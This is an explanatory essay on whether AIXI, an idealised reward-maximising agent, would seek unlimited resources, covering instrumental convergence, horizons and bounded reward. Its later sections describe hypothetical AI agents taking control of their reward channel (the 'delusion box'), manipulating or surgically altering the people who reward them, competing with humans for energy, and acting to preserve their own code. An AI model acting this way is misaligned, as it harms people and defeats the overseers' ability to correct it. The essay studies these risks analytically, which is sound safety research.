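# Would AIXI seek unlimited resources, and what would that show about real AI systems?

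## What is AIXI, and what would it mean for it to seek unlimited resources?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 and developed it in his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). It builds on sequential decision theory, which gives the best way to act over time but requires the probabilities of the outcomes. AIXI uses Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, to supply those probabilities when they are unknown. At every step, it picks the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight.

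Nobody can build AIXI. It is incomputable, meaning that no program could calculate its choices exactly, however much time and memory it had. Its definition also places the agent's own computation outside the world it acts on. AIXI is useful as a theoretical limit. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, places AIXI at the top of the scale of machine intelligence, above every system that anyone could run.

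According to a well-known argument about AI risk, a sufficiently intelligent machine would gather resources without limit whatever its goal, because resources help with nearly every goal. "Resources" here means matter, energy, computing power, money and anything else that increases what an agent can bring about. AIXI seems a natural test case because it is, by one definition, the most intelligent agent possible, and its formula fits on one line.

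### The cycle of action, observation and reward

The agent and its environment, which is everything outside the agent, take turns. In each cycle the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate the set-up with a game of two coins. In each cycle the agent guesses how many heads will come up, 0, 1 or 2, and a right guess earns a dollar. If the coins are fair, guessing 1 is right half the time, and each of the other guesses is right a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, a different guess may be better. The agent is not told the rules and receives only observations and rewards, so it has to learn from these which guess is best.

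The agent always maximises reward, but its environment determines what produces that reward, which could be winning a game, solving a puzzle or a person pressing a button. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) gives a practical reason for this design, which is that humans will eventually be the environment the agent interacts with, and they will want to dictate what counts as good.

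### Environments as programs

AIXI does not initially know which environment it faces, so it treats every program as a candidate for that environment. Each program takes in actions and returns observations and rewards. The programs run on a fixed universal Turing machine (an idealised general-purpose computer) called the reference machine. Its programming language determines each program's length in bits.

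The universal prior gives a program of length ℓ bits a starting weight of 2 to the power −ℓ, so each additional bit halves the weight. This is exactly the chance that a series of coin flips, fed to the machine as input, would spell out that program. The prior makes Occam's razor precise, the rule that one should prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well. It also handles environments that involve real chance. If the environment tosses a fair coin, some programs have the result "heads" written into them and others have "tails". Writing in either result takes one extra bit, which halves the program's weight and so matches the coin's probability of one half.

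The agent then learns by discarding every program whose output disagrees with what it has observed. The remaining programs keep their relative weights. Legg and Hutter illustrate Occam's razor with a question from intelligence tests. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 fits the rule "two times k", which makes the next number 10. It also fits the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, which makes the next number 58. The prior gives the doubling rule more weight because it takes fewer bits to write down. Once the agent sees the fifth number, it can discard at least one of the two rules.

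How quickly the prior learns depends on how complicated the true environment is. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the true environment μ. For the prediction of binary sequences, Solomonoff proved that the expected squared error of the predictions, summed over an infinite future, stays below about 0.35 times K(μ), up to a constant. The prior therefore learns a world with short laws quickly. Hutter warns that no comparable guarantee about reward can hold for any agent that acts. An agent, unlike a predictor, may make a mistake it can't recover from.

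### Planning, and the formula

To choose an action, AIXI needs more than probabilities for the environment's next reply, because the value of acting now also depends on what the agent will do later, which depends on what it will have seen by then. AIXI therefore works backwards from the last cycle whose reward counts. For every history that could lead to that cycle, it finds the action with the highest expected reward. It then goes back one cycle and finds the best action there, averaging over the environment's possible replies and assuming it will make the later choices it has already worked out. It repeats this until it reaches the present.

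In the notation of Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), the action in cycle k is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from the right.

- The condition under the last sum runs program q on the reference machine U, with the actions a₁ to aₘ as input, and keeps q only if its output is exactly the listed observations and rewards. Up to cycle k−1 that list is the real history, so this is where the contradicted programs fall away. From cycle k onwards it is one imagined future.
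- The sum of 2 to the −ℓ(q) adds up the weights of the programs that would produce that future. Apart from a constant, it is the future's probability. Hutter drops the constant because it is the same for every action and cannot change which one comes out best.
- The square bracket is the total reward that the agent would collect in that future, from now until cycle m.
- The alternating sums and maxima are the backward calculation: an average over the replies o and r, a maximum over the actions a.
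- The "arg max" at the front returns the best action itself instead of the reward expected from it.

The last cycle, m, sets the horizon, which is how far ahead the agent counts rewards. The value of a policy is the total reward the agent expects within the horizon if it follows that policy. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) define AIXI even more compactly, as the policy with the highest value in a single mixture of all the candidate environments, each included in proportion to its weight.

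### Why rewards have a ceiling, and what the horizon does

Hutter keeps the averages meaningful by assuming that every reward lies between 0 and a fixed maximum, which most later work sets at 1. A short program can print a number far larger than 2 to the power of the program's length. If rewards could be any size, a few very improbable programs that predict enormous rewards could therefore dominate the average, or the average might not exist. With rewards between 0 and 1, no program can contribute more than its weight multiplied by the number of cycles.

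Even if each reward is capped, the total over an endless life can be infinite, so the definition needs another way to keep it finite. The formula above cuts the sum off at m. Kim and Lee instead multiply a reward t cycles away by γ to the power t, with γ below 1, and scale the total so that it also lies between 0 and 1. Legg and Hutter reject discounting for their purpose because it limits how far ahead an agent plans. With γ at 0.95, an agent plans about 20 cycles ahead, and for any such limit, some task requires more foresight. They instead require that the environment never give more than 1 in total reward over the agent's whole existence.

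The choice of horizon has large effects on behaviour. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 per cycle with another that explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 per cycle. After 100 cycles the totals are 90 and 36. The explorer catches up at cycle 640, and by cycle 1,000 it leads by 936 to 900. Gathering resources usually means accepting less reward now for more later, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. Hutter concedes that the horizon is the one nontrivial choice that his otherwise parameter-free definition leaves open. Genewein and colleagues agree that for tasks without a fixed end there is no uniquely correct way to trade near rewards against distant ones.

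### The Legg-Hutter score

The claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible rests on a particular measure. Legg and Hutter begin with an informal definition, distilled from many that psychologists have proposed: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal version scores a policy π as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

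Here E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, V is the total reward that π can expect in environment μ, and the factor 2 to the −K(μ) gives simple environments more weight. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it does superbly in one rather complex environment and badly in nearly all the others. It scores lower than a crude program that keeps a table of which action earned reward after which observation. AIXI has the highest score, as expected, since Legg and Hutter derived the score from the equations that define AIXI.

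An agent can do best on a weighted average across worlds and still do badly in a particular one. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each, and the player wins the note by saying yes. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player says yes without hesitating. The questioner shoots the player at the thirteenth "yes", even though saying yes was the intelligent choice given the evidence.

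The score measures only expected reward. Two agents that collect the same rewards score the same, even if one controls far more resources. So the statement "the most intelligent agent would gather resources", applied to AIXI, can only mean that gathering resources raises expected reward under the universal prior, given the history so far.

### A choice between two programs

Suppose that only two programs still fit the agent's history, A, which is 10 bits long, and B, which is 13 bits long. The agent can either stay as it is or expand by building more equipment. The new equipment increases the agent's reward in the world of program A, but in the world of program B an operator cuts off the reward if the agent makes any attempt to expand.

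| Program | Length | Share of the weight | Total reward if the agent stays | Total reward if it expands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 bits | 8/9 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 13 bits | 1/9 | 5 | 0 |

The three-bit difference in length makes the odds 8 to 1 in favour of A. Staying is worth 5 whichever program is true. Expanding is worth 8/9 × 6 + 1/9 × 0, or about 5.33, so AIXI expands. If the programs were equally long, expanding would be worth 3 and AIXI would stay. The two choices are worth the same at odds of 5 to 1. A two-bit difference gives odds of only 4 to 1, which makes expanding worth 4.8, so AIXI would stay. One bit of program length therefore changes AIXI's choice, and program length depends on the reference machine's language.

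The horizon can also determine whether AIXI expands. Suppose the totals in the table are earned over ten cycles. Staying earns 0.5 per cycle. Expanding in world A earns nothing for the first two cycles, while the agent builds, then 0.75 in each of the remaining eight. If the horizon shrinks from ten cycles to eight, staying and expanding have the same expected total reward, 4. Below eight, AIXI stays put, even though its beliefs about the two worlds haven't changed.

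If a third action revealed whether the agent was in world A or world B before it had to commit, the agent could expand in A for 6 and stay in B for 5, an average of 5.89. AIXI would give up as much as 0.56 of reward for this information, the difference between 5.89 and 5.33. The formula needs no separate term for curiosity, because the agent takes its maximum after it has seen the environment's reply. According to Genewein and colleagues, AIXI in general explores where it expects the knowledge to raise later reward, and stops once it is certain enough.

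### Where an appetite for resources could come from

The result of that calculation doesn't depend on the word "expand", and would be the same if the two actions were called "left" and "right". AIXI's formula has symbols for actions, observations, rewards, programs, their lengths and a last cycle, but none for matter, energy, money or computing power. Legg and Hutter mention a very complex environment in which the reward is always at its maximum, no matter what the agent does. Every policy is optimal there, including one that does nothing, so an agent certain of being in that environment would have no reason to prefer more resources to fewer. If AIXI does seek resources, the reason must lie in the environments that hold most of the weight among those consistent with its history.

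This doesn't weaken the argument about resources, which never relied on a built-in craving for them. Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He noted that computation and physical action use up space, time, matter and free energy, and concluded, in a passage quoted in *Instrumental convergence* on Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources." Arbital compares this to air travel, where everyone on an aeroplane has a ticket because they want to get somewhere, and nobody needs a special drive to buy tickets.

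The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the idea in a 2012 paper and in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), calling it instrumental convergence. He argued that certain means would improve an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many kinds of intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The means he lists are self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and the acquisition of resources. One of his examples is an agent that wants only to calculate digits of π. Bostrom writes that in many situations even this agent would have reason to acquire "an unlimited amount of physical resources" and to eliminate potential threats. Those threats might include humans, who are also made of matter the agent could use.

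Bostrom's thesis has to be adapted before it applies to AIXI. Bostrom holds the world fixed, varies what the agent wants, and asks which means are useful for most goals. Arbital makes this partly formal by treating short programs as goals and calling a strategy convergent if it contains the best policy for at least 90 per cent of them. AIXI has one goal, reward, but its environment can vary, including whatever in it produces the reward. For AIXI, "useful for most goals" therefore has to become "useful in the environment programs that carry most of the weight". A strategy could meet one of these conditions and not the other, because the weights depend on AIXI's history. A history in which a person rewards modest behaviour is consistent with different programs from one in which a machine gives a reward for each ton of steel.

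Even where the thesis is meant to apply, the argument for it has a doubtful step. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that Bostrom wrongly infers "agents are likely to pursue them" from "these things would be valuable to have". Being a billionaire would help most people with most of their aims, but few try to become one because the attempt takes years and will probably fail. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to accumulate resources first, since that would only delay the delivery. Arbital similarly concedes that showing a strategy beats doing nothing does not show that it beats every alternative. It also holds that a strategy as broad as "acquire resources" is unlikely to lose to its opposite. This is plausible for an unopposed agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, but much less so for the agent delivering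 milk.

A common reply to Gallow's point is that a superintelligence would be able to acquire resources at little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so any claim about low costs is already a claim about the agent's desires. For AIXI, this dispute becomes a matter of calculation, because the only cost in its formula is forgone reward, whether through delay, effort or the chance that the attempt fails.

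The claim that AIXI would seek unlimited resources can mean at least three things, some much stronger than others. Let V(R) be the highest total reward the agent can expect within its horizon when it already controls resources R, and let c be the expected reward it gives up to obtain a further amount Δ.

1. The agent has some reason to gather resources: V(R + Δ) is greater than V(R).
2. That reason outweighs the costs: V(R + Δ) − c is greater than V(R).
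3. No amount is ever enough: for every R, however large, there is some further Δ for which the gain still outweighs the cost.

Each claim implies the one above it but not the one below. When programs A and B have equal length, the agent would do better with the extra equipment if it could get it without giving anything up. It therefore has a reason to gather resources, but trying would lose more than it gains. With the 10-bit and 13-bit programs, the gain outweighs the loss for one expansion of one size, but this doesn't show whether it would for a second expansion or a thousandth.

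Omohundro's sentence, by itself, means only that more resources would help. Bostrom's π calculator example depends on the claim that no amount is ever enough, and much of the support for that claim comes from the goal he chose. π has no last digit, so additional hardware could always compute another one. AIXI's goal, by contrast, is a sum of rewards up to its horizon, and each reward is at most 1.

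## Can an agent with bounded reward want unlimited resources?

Because no reward exceeds 1, an agent with 1,000 cycles left can collect a total reward of at most 1,000. This suggests an objection to the idea that AIXI would gather resources without end. Once it has enough to earn full reward in every remaining cycle, more resources would not increase its total reward, so it should stop.

The usual reply is that AIXI maximises the reward it expects, while the ceiling limits the reward it actually receives. Its expected total would reach the ceiling of 1,000 only if it were certain that nothing could go wrong, and under the universal prior it never is. For any history so far, some program reproduces that history exactly and then gives no further reward, and this program always keeps some weight. The expected total therefore stays below the ceiling, and more resources may help to raise it.

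In his talk *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares (2017) uses the example of an enchanted broom that has to fill a cauldron. The broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, so it can never score more than 1. But a 99.99 per cent chance of a full cauldron has a higher expected score than a 99.9 per cent chance, as Soares notes in his slides, *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*. A broom with resources to spare would use them to raise that chance. Bostrom's version, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 12* summarises, is an agent that wants only ten paperclips. After it has apparently made them, it can go on reducing the chance that it hasn't. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, recounts an older example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who imagined a machine that turns the whole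 Earth into computing resources to raise its chance of proving a single conjecture.

Hutter and Michael Cohen give the version closest to AIXI in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation. The article is a popular account of *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022). Their agent receives a number between 0 and 1 through a camera and has learned to care about what the camera sees. It could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or interfering people. Hutter and Cohen conclude that humans would have to compete with the agent for "every joule of usable energy on Earth".

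These examples make a good case that extra resources would help, but they leave out the time and effort needed to get them. The broom's score has no term for either, so the broom loses nothing by spending more of both to become more certain. Soares contrasts the broom's goal with what he calls a "Task", a goal limited in space, time, how far it can be fulfilled and how much effort it requires. AIXI's reward is limited in size and, through the horizon, in time, but it puts no limit on effort.

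### Putting numbers on the reply

Suppose that an agent receives a reward of 1 per step for 1,000 steps, as long as its reward channel survives. The reward channel is the route by which reward reaches the agent. In each step the channel fails for good with a probability of 1 per cent divided by (1 + R), where R is the amount of resources that the agent holds and uses for protection. The expected total is the sum, over all the steps, of the chance that the channel is still working:

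$$V(R)=\sum_{t=1}^{1000}\left(1-\frac{0.01}{1+R}\right)^{t}$$

| Resources R | Chance of failure per step | Expected total reward | Gain over the row above | Highest risk worth taking to get here from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99 | – | – |
| 9 | 0.1% | 632 | 533 | 84% |
| 99 | 0.01% | 952 | 320 | 34% |
| 999 | 0.001% | 995 | 43 | 4.4% |
| 9,999 | 0.0001% | 999.5 | 4.5 | 0.45% |

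The gain from extra resources never falls to zero, but it soon becomes tiny. The first unit adds about 99 to the expected total, the hundredth about 0.46 and the thousandth about 0.005. For large R, the shortfall from 1,000 is roughly 5,005 divided by (1 + R), so multiplying the resources by ten cuts the shortfall to about a tenth.

Now suppose that each move down the table uses up 50 units of expected reward. The agent makes the first two expansions, which gain 533 and 320, but refuses the third, which would gain only 43, so it stops at 99. It would also refuse any larger expansion, since even perfect safety would add only 48 to its expected reward.

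Shrinking gains are common when there is a best possible result. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012) gives the example of drawing numbered balls from an urn, putting each one back and keeping track of the highest number. The expected maximum rises with every draw, but by less each time. If the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected maximum after n draws is n/(n + 1), which is 0.9 after nine draws and 0.99 after ninety-nine. If 0.01 is deducted for each draw, a person who has to fix the number of draws in advance should choose nine, because the tenth adds only 0.009.

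### The condition for never stopping

If the agent acquires resources one unit at a time, no amount is ever enough only if the next unit always gains more than its cost, c(R):

$$V(R+1)-V(R)>c(R)\quad\text{for every }R.$$

The ceiling on reward makes this hard to satisfy. However many units the agent acquires, its total gain can't exceed 1,000, so the reward it gives up to acquire them can't total more than 1,000 either. To keep acquiring units forever, it would have to give up less and less reward for each one, with the amount shrinking towards zero. If it gave up one point of reward for every unit, it would acquire fewer than 1,000. In the example, the reward given up per unit would have to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the square of the resources already held.

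However, the agent might give up nothing by building defences. Suppose it has taken control of the reward channel, so that it receives full reward whatever it does, as long as the channel works. It then has no better use for its actions. If building defences also carries no risk, the agent should always build more. A cap on reward doesn't prevent endless acquisition in this case, so relying on the cap alone to limit what an agent acquires is a mistake.

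The camera example comes close to this case. Its conclusion depends on Hutter and Cohen's stated assumptions that an agent could gain that much power and that sufficiently advanced agents would beat humans in a direct contest. In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen limits the claim to long-term planners capable of taking over the world, which he says "appears to be hard". An agent that can't lose such a contest risks almost nothing by seeking more resources, but a weaker agent with the same goal and the same beliefs about asteroids may find the attempt too dangerous.

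### What moves the stopping point

The last column of the table shows the highest chance of failure the agent would accept, assuming that a failed attempt destroys the channel at once and ends all future reward. With no protection, the agent would accept up to an 84 per cent chance of failure to reach 9 units, because it expects to lose the channel soon anyway. At 999 units, it would refuse any attempt to reach 9,999 with a failure risk above 0.45 per cent. So a cap on reward makes the agent cautious only when it is already well protected. This matters if the resources belong to someone else, because Hutter and Cohen list people among the threats to the camera, and taking people's energy is likely to make them interfere.

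Delay has a similar effect. If the expansion from 99 to 999 units stops the reward for 44 steps, it isn't worth making, even if nothing can go wrong in the meantime. The same expansion gains 43 with 1,000 steps left but only 0.45 with 100 left, so an agent with a fixed last step has less reason to expand as that step approaches.

Discounting also makes the agent stop expanding sooner. If each reward counts 1 per cent less than the one before, the first four totals in the table become about 50, 91, 99 and 99.9. The third expansion then adds only 0.9, so the agent stops at 99 if expanding would lose it one unit of reward. Hutter notes that geometric discounting is appropriate when the agent has a fixed probability of surviving each cycle. A 1 per cent discount therefore has almost the same effect as an extra 1 per cent risk per cycle that no defence can reduce. This is one reason Cohen and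 colleagues consider "myopia", or giving an agent a short horizon, as an approach for advanced agents, although they also have concerns about it.

The example's risk formula favours the reply because it lets resources reduce the risk as far as the agent likes. But AIXI can't rule out some programs that will cut off its reward no matter how much it owns. These programs lower its expected total reward but give it no reason to acquire anything. If extra resources stop reducing the risk beyond some point, the agent gains nothing from them and is indifferent to having more.

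AIXI's estimate of the danger can also fall without AIXI using any resources. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that AIXI becomes asymptotically certain that it won't die if it takes the actions it actually takes, though it may still believe that other actions would kill it.

Usable energy is finite, both on Earth and in what the forum post *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* calls the "cosmic endowment", the total space and resources of the accessible universe. No agent can hold unlimited resources, whatever it wants, so in practice the strong claim means that the agent would take everything within reach. If only 500 units exist and taking them has no downside, the agent in the example takes all 500. If they are far away, it also has to wait for them, so the disadvantages of delay apply again.

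### Why removing the cap doesn't help

Even if the cap on reward is what makes the gains shrink, removing it doesn't rescue the strong claim for AIXI, because AIXI considers every computable world. Removing the cap can work for an agent that considers only a few possible worlds and values each additional paperclip as much as the last. That agent's expected score can rise without limit as its resources grow, so if a paperclip is always worth more than the resources used to make it, the agent never stops making them.

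The mathematician Peter de Blanc proved why in two short papers about utility, the general term for whatever score an agent tries to maximise. de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers a single reply from an unknown environment. If a program can calculate the utility of each reply, the expected utility has a finite value only if the utility is bounded. de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent that keeps acting and observing, under these assumptions:

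- The agent gives every computable environment a probability above zero, and a program can calculate a positive lower bound on that probability from the environment's description. The universal prior meets this condition, with 2 to the minus program length as the bound.
- Utility depends only on what the agent perceives. De Blanc calls this perhaps the most questionable of his assumptions, since it is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about the families themselves.
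- Utility is "computably unbounded from above". A program can examine the beginning of a sequence of perceptions and guarantee a minimum utility however the sequence continues, and there is no limit to how high these guarantees can go.

The expected utility of every policy is therefore either infinite or undefined. If utility is unbounded in both directions, expected utility is always undefined.

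The proof relies on the fact that short programs can print enormous numbers.

1. Put all programs in a list, and let B(j) be the largest number that any of the first j programs prints. B grows so fast that it exceeds every computable function infinitely often. If some computable function eventually stayed above B, one could write a program that works out its own place in the list and prints a number larger than the function allows there, which is a contradiction.
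2. Turn each program that prints a number n into an environment. This environment first reproduces everything the agent has seen so far. It then runs the program to obtain n, and gives the agent a sequence of perceptions with a utility of at least n.
3. Multiply each environment's utility by its probability. A program can calculate a lower bound on these probabilities, so they can't shrink faster than some computable rate. The utilities grow as fast as B, which overtakes that rate again and again. Infinitely many environments therefore contribute at least 1 each to the expected utility, and the sum can't be finite.

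The environments in the second step ignore the agent's actions, so they contribute the same amount to every policy. Gathering resources, giving them away and doing nothing all have infinite or undefined expected utility, which leaves AIXI with no basis for preferring one to another. A short horizon doesn't solve the problem, because the 2007 result holds even for a single reply.

De Blanc suggests four ways to avoid this problem. One is to consider fewer environments, as the paperclip agent above does, but the agent then loses AIXI's generality. Another is to let utility depend on something other than perceptions. His theorem then doesn't apply, and the answer depends on the utility function. A third is to use a utility function that no program can calculate. De Blanc's example is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's perceptions. This length has no upper limit, but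 its average is finite because only environments with long programs, which are improbable, can produce high scores. The fourth, which de Blanc thinks may be the simplest, is to keep utility bounded, so that the limit on the total gain applies again.

Infinite expected values can also lead to absurd behaviour. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss. Every prize is finite, but the expected prize is infinite. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) considers an agent that has just played and can play again if it gives up its winnings and pays a fee. A naive maximiser of expected value always accepts, because its winnings are finite and the next game's expected prize is infinite. It therefore plays for ever, losing its winnings and the fee each time.

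### Putting off the reward for ever

A similar problem can arise even when no reward exceeds 1, if the agent's lifetime is infinite. Hutter noted in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) that the definition fails for infinite lifetimes. His 2003 overview illustrates the failure with an agent that can work or take a holiday. The reward is 0 for each day of work and 1 for each day of holiday. After k days of uninterrupted work, the agent may take k² days of holiday, so 10 days of work allow 100 days off.

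An agent that lives for 110 days should work for the first 10 and take the other 100 off, for a total reward of 100. If it alternated two days of work with four days off, it would collect only about 73. The longer an agent lives, the longer it should work before it stops, so one that lives for 10,100 days should work for the first 100. For an agent that lives for ever, another day of work would always earn a longer holiday, so it never stops working and its total reward is zero, the worst possible result. Hutter heads this passage "Immortal agents are lazy", although the immortal agent in this example works every day.

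If work stands for gathering resources and holiday for using them, the agent accumulates resources endlessly. It would do this even if its reward channel were perfectly safe, so it isn't accumulating them to protect the channel. A mistaken belief isn't the cause either, since an agent that knows exactly how its environment works also fails in Hutter's example.

A finite horizon can also make the agent work forever, as long as it recedes fast enough. Suppose the agent has worked for 10 days and looks 1,000 days ahead. Its best plan is to work for 22 more days and then take 978 days off. If it looks 32,768 days ahead by day 32, its best plan is to work for another 149 days. Each horizon is the cube of the agent's age in days, and if the horizon keeps growing at that rate, the agent never takes its holiday. By contrast, an agent that looks ahead only as far as its own age takes its holiday on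 day 10, because it can already fill the next 10 days with reward. Hutter considers a horizon of this kind and finds it rather human, since people seldom plan further ahead than the number of years they have already lived. But he is uncomfortable building such a limit into a theory of ideal intelligence.

Postponement can also occur with an ordinary discount function. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) reports experiments with simulated agents that know their environment and choose actions by sampling possible futures. One discount function made the agent look further ahead as it aged, which affected when it collected distant rewards. Hyperbolic discounting, under which an agent can change which of two future rewards it prefers as they come closer, could make the agent procrastinate.

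Hutter was unsure how much the choice of horizon matters. He thought any sufficiently large and simple number, such as 2 to the power of 2¹⁶, might do, but also that the choice might turn out to be a central problem for AI planning in general. Later papers, such as *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), use discounting to define an AIXI with an infinite horizon. If each cycle has a fixed weight and the weights have a finite total, working for ever is worth zero, which is less than the value of taking even one holiday. An agent that plans with these weights will therefore eventually stop working, although it may work for an extremely long time first.

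## What would AIXI do once it could control its own reward?

A cap on reward does not limit what an agent acquires if the agent already controls its reward channel and can build defences without risk. This case matters for AIXI only if AIXI would take control of the channel and would then have a use for resources.

Taking control of the reward channel instead of doing the intended task is usually called wireheading. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, traces the word to a 1954 experiment in which rats neglected eating to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres. An agent that gets its reward from people can also influence the human judgements that determine its reward, which *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls feedback tampering. According to Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter discussed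 in his 2005 book whether AIXI might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it. Hibbard's own example is an agent that earns reward by helping a person, then performs brain surgery on that person so that the reward comes whether it helps or not.

Hutter returns to the subject in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) and asks whether AIXI would hack its reward system. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, he hopes mathematics might eventually settle whether AIXI would be benign to humans or would kill or enslave them.

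### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* presents a simple model of wireheading. The model divides the environment into an inner environment, which is the ordinary world, and a "delusion box" between this world and the agent's sensors. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action for the inner environment and a program for the box. The box runs the program on whatever the inner environment sends and passes the result to the agent. At first it passes everything on unchanged. The box stands for any shortcut an agent might find in the real world, such as reprogramming the hardware that gives out its reward.

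Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and let r be the average reward per step it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. The largest possible reward is 1.

- If the agent uses the box, it receives 1 per step when the box exists. Even if it receives nothing when the box doesn't exist, its expected reward per step is at least P.
- If the agent leaves the box alone, it expects r when the box exists and at most 1 when it doesn't. Its expected reward per step is at most Pr + (1 − P).

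The agent therefore uses the box once

$$P>Pr+(1-P),\qquad\text{which is the same as}\qquad P>\frac{1}{2-r}.$$

The threshold is two thirds if the agent expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box. It falls to one half if the agent expects no reward, and rises to 91 per cent if it expects 0.9. An agent that already expects full reward has nothing to gain from the box.

These thresholds are upper limits because they assume the worst case for using the box, in which trying to use a box that doesn't exist earns nothing and not trying earns full reward if there is no box. If the agent expects r from leaving the box alone whether or not it exists, it tries to use the box once P exceeds r, so with an average reward of 0.5 the threshold drops from two thirds to one half. If sending a program to a non-existent box doesn't reduce the agent's reward, any probability above zero is enough.

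Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored its environment and that P is as high as their argument needs, so they don't show that AIXI would come to believe in the box. Given those assumptions, the argument works for an agent with any prior, not just the universal prior, as Hibbard points out, though he also notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments "are not complete proofs". *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, includes a small grid world that illustrates the same incentive. If the agent visits a particular tile, it can alter its sensors so that every reward reads about 10¹⁶.

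Ring and Orseau compare the reward-maximiser with three other agents. All four plan the same way and differ only in what they value and how they weight the future. AIXI is the reward-maximiser with the universal prior.

| Agent | What it values | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising | The reward contained in each observation | Yes, to set every reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached its goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce those observations itself |
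| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many possible environments as it can | Not consistently |

The goal-seeking agent may use the box even if it thinks the box is unlikely to exist. The value of reaching its goal halves with every step of delay. If actually reaching the goal takes 10 steps and faking the necessary observations takes 3, the box offers 2⁷, or 128, times as much value. The agent therefore uses the box once it assigns a probability above 1 in 128 to the box's existence. The knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box because it learns nothing about the inner environment from observations it has written itself.

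The reward-maximiser uses the box because its goal is to maximise a number in its own input. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates the inner reward, which reflects what has happened in the world, from the observed reward, which a delusion may have altered. AIXI's formula adds up only the observed rewards. If the agent sets its sensor to always report 1, the sum reaches its maximum even when the inner reward is zero.

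Hibbard contrasts this with his concern for his dogs. When they are out of sight, he judges how happy they are from what he believes about them, so a false picture of happy dogs wouldn't satisfy him. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a similar agent, which evaluates the expected outcome of each plan with its current reward-giving mechanism. That mechanism gives a low score to plans for hacking it. AIXI has no such mechanism and receives its reward from the environment, so *Embedded Agency* predicts that it would use its intelligence to take control of the reward button.

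### When the environment can rewrite the agent

An agent with a permanent delusion box faces no danger, so Ring and Orseau add one in the second stage of their model, where the environment can read and alter the agent's code. The code is now part of the inner environment, although an infinitely fast device outside it still runs the code. In each step the agent chooses an ordinary action, a program for the box and a description of the code that should run next. The environment then returns the code that will actually run. This departs from AIXI's definition, under which the environment cannot affect the agent's computation.

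Ring and Orseau compare the reward-maximiser with a "survival agent", which scores 1 in each step in which its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. They argue that the best reward-maximiser behaves exactly like the best survival agent under these conditions:

- The agent already knows its true environment, so it has nothing to learn.
- Its code can take only two forms, the original and a "simpleton". The simpleton takes the same ordinary action in every step and makes the box report a reward of zero.
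- The box works for as long as the agent needs it, and the inner environment can't interfere with the program inside it.
- The rest of the agent's observation has room for all the information that the true reward carried. The agent can therefore overwrite the reward without losing sight of any danger.
- Both agents look equally far ahead.

While its original code is running, the agent sets the box to report a reward of 1. If the simpleton replaces that code, the box reports 0. The agent therefore gets full reward exactly when its code is intact, so reward and survival are the same number at every step. An agent that maximises reward therefore makes the same choices as one that maximises survival over the same horizon.

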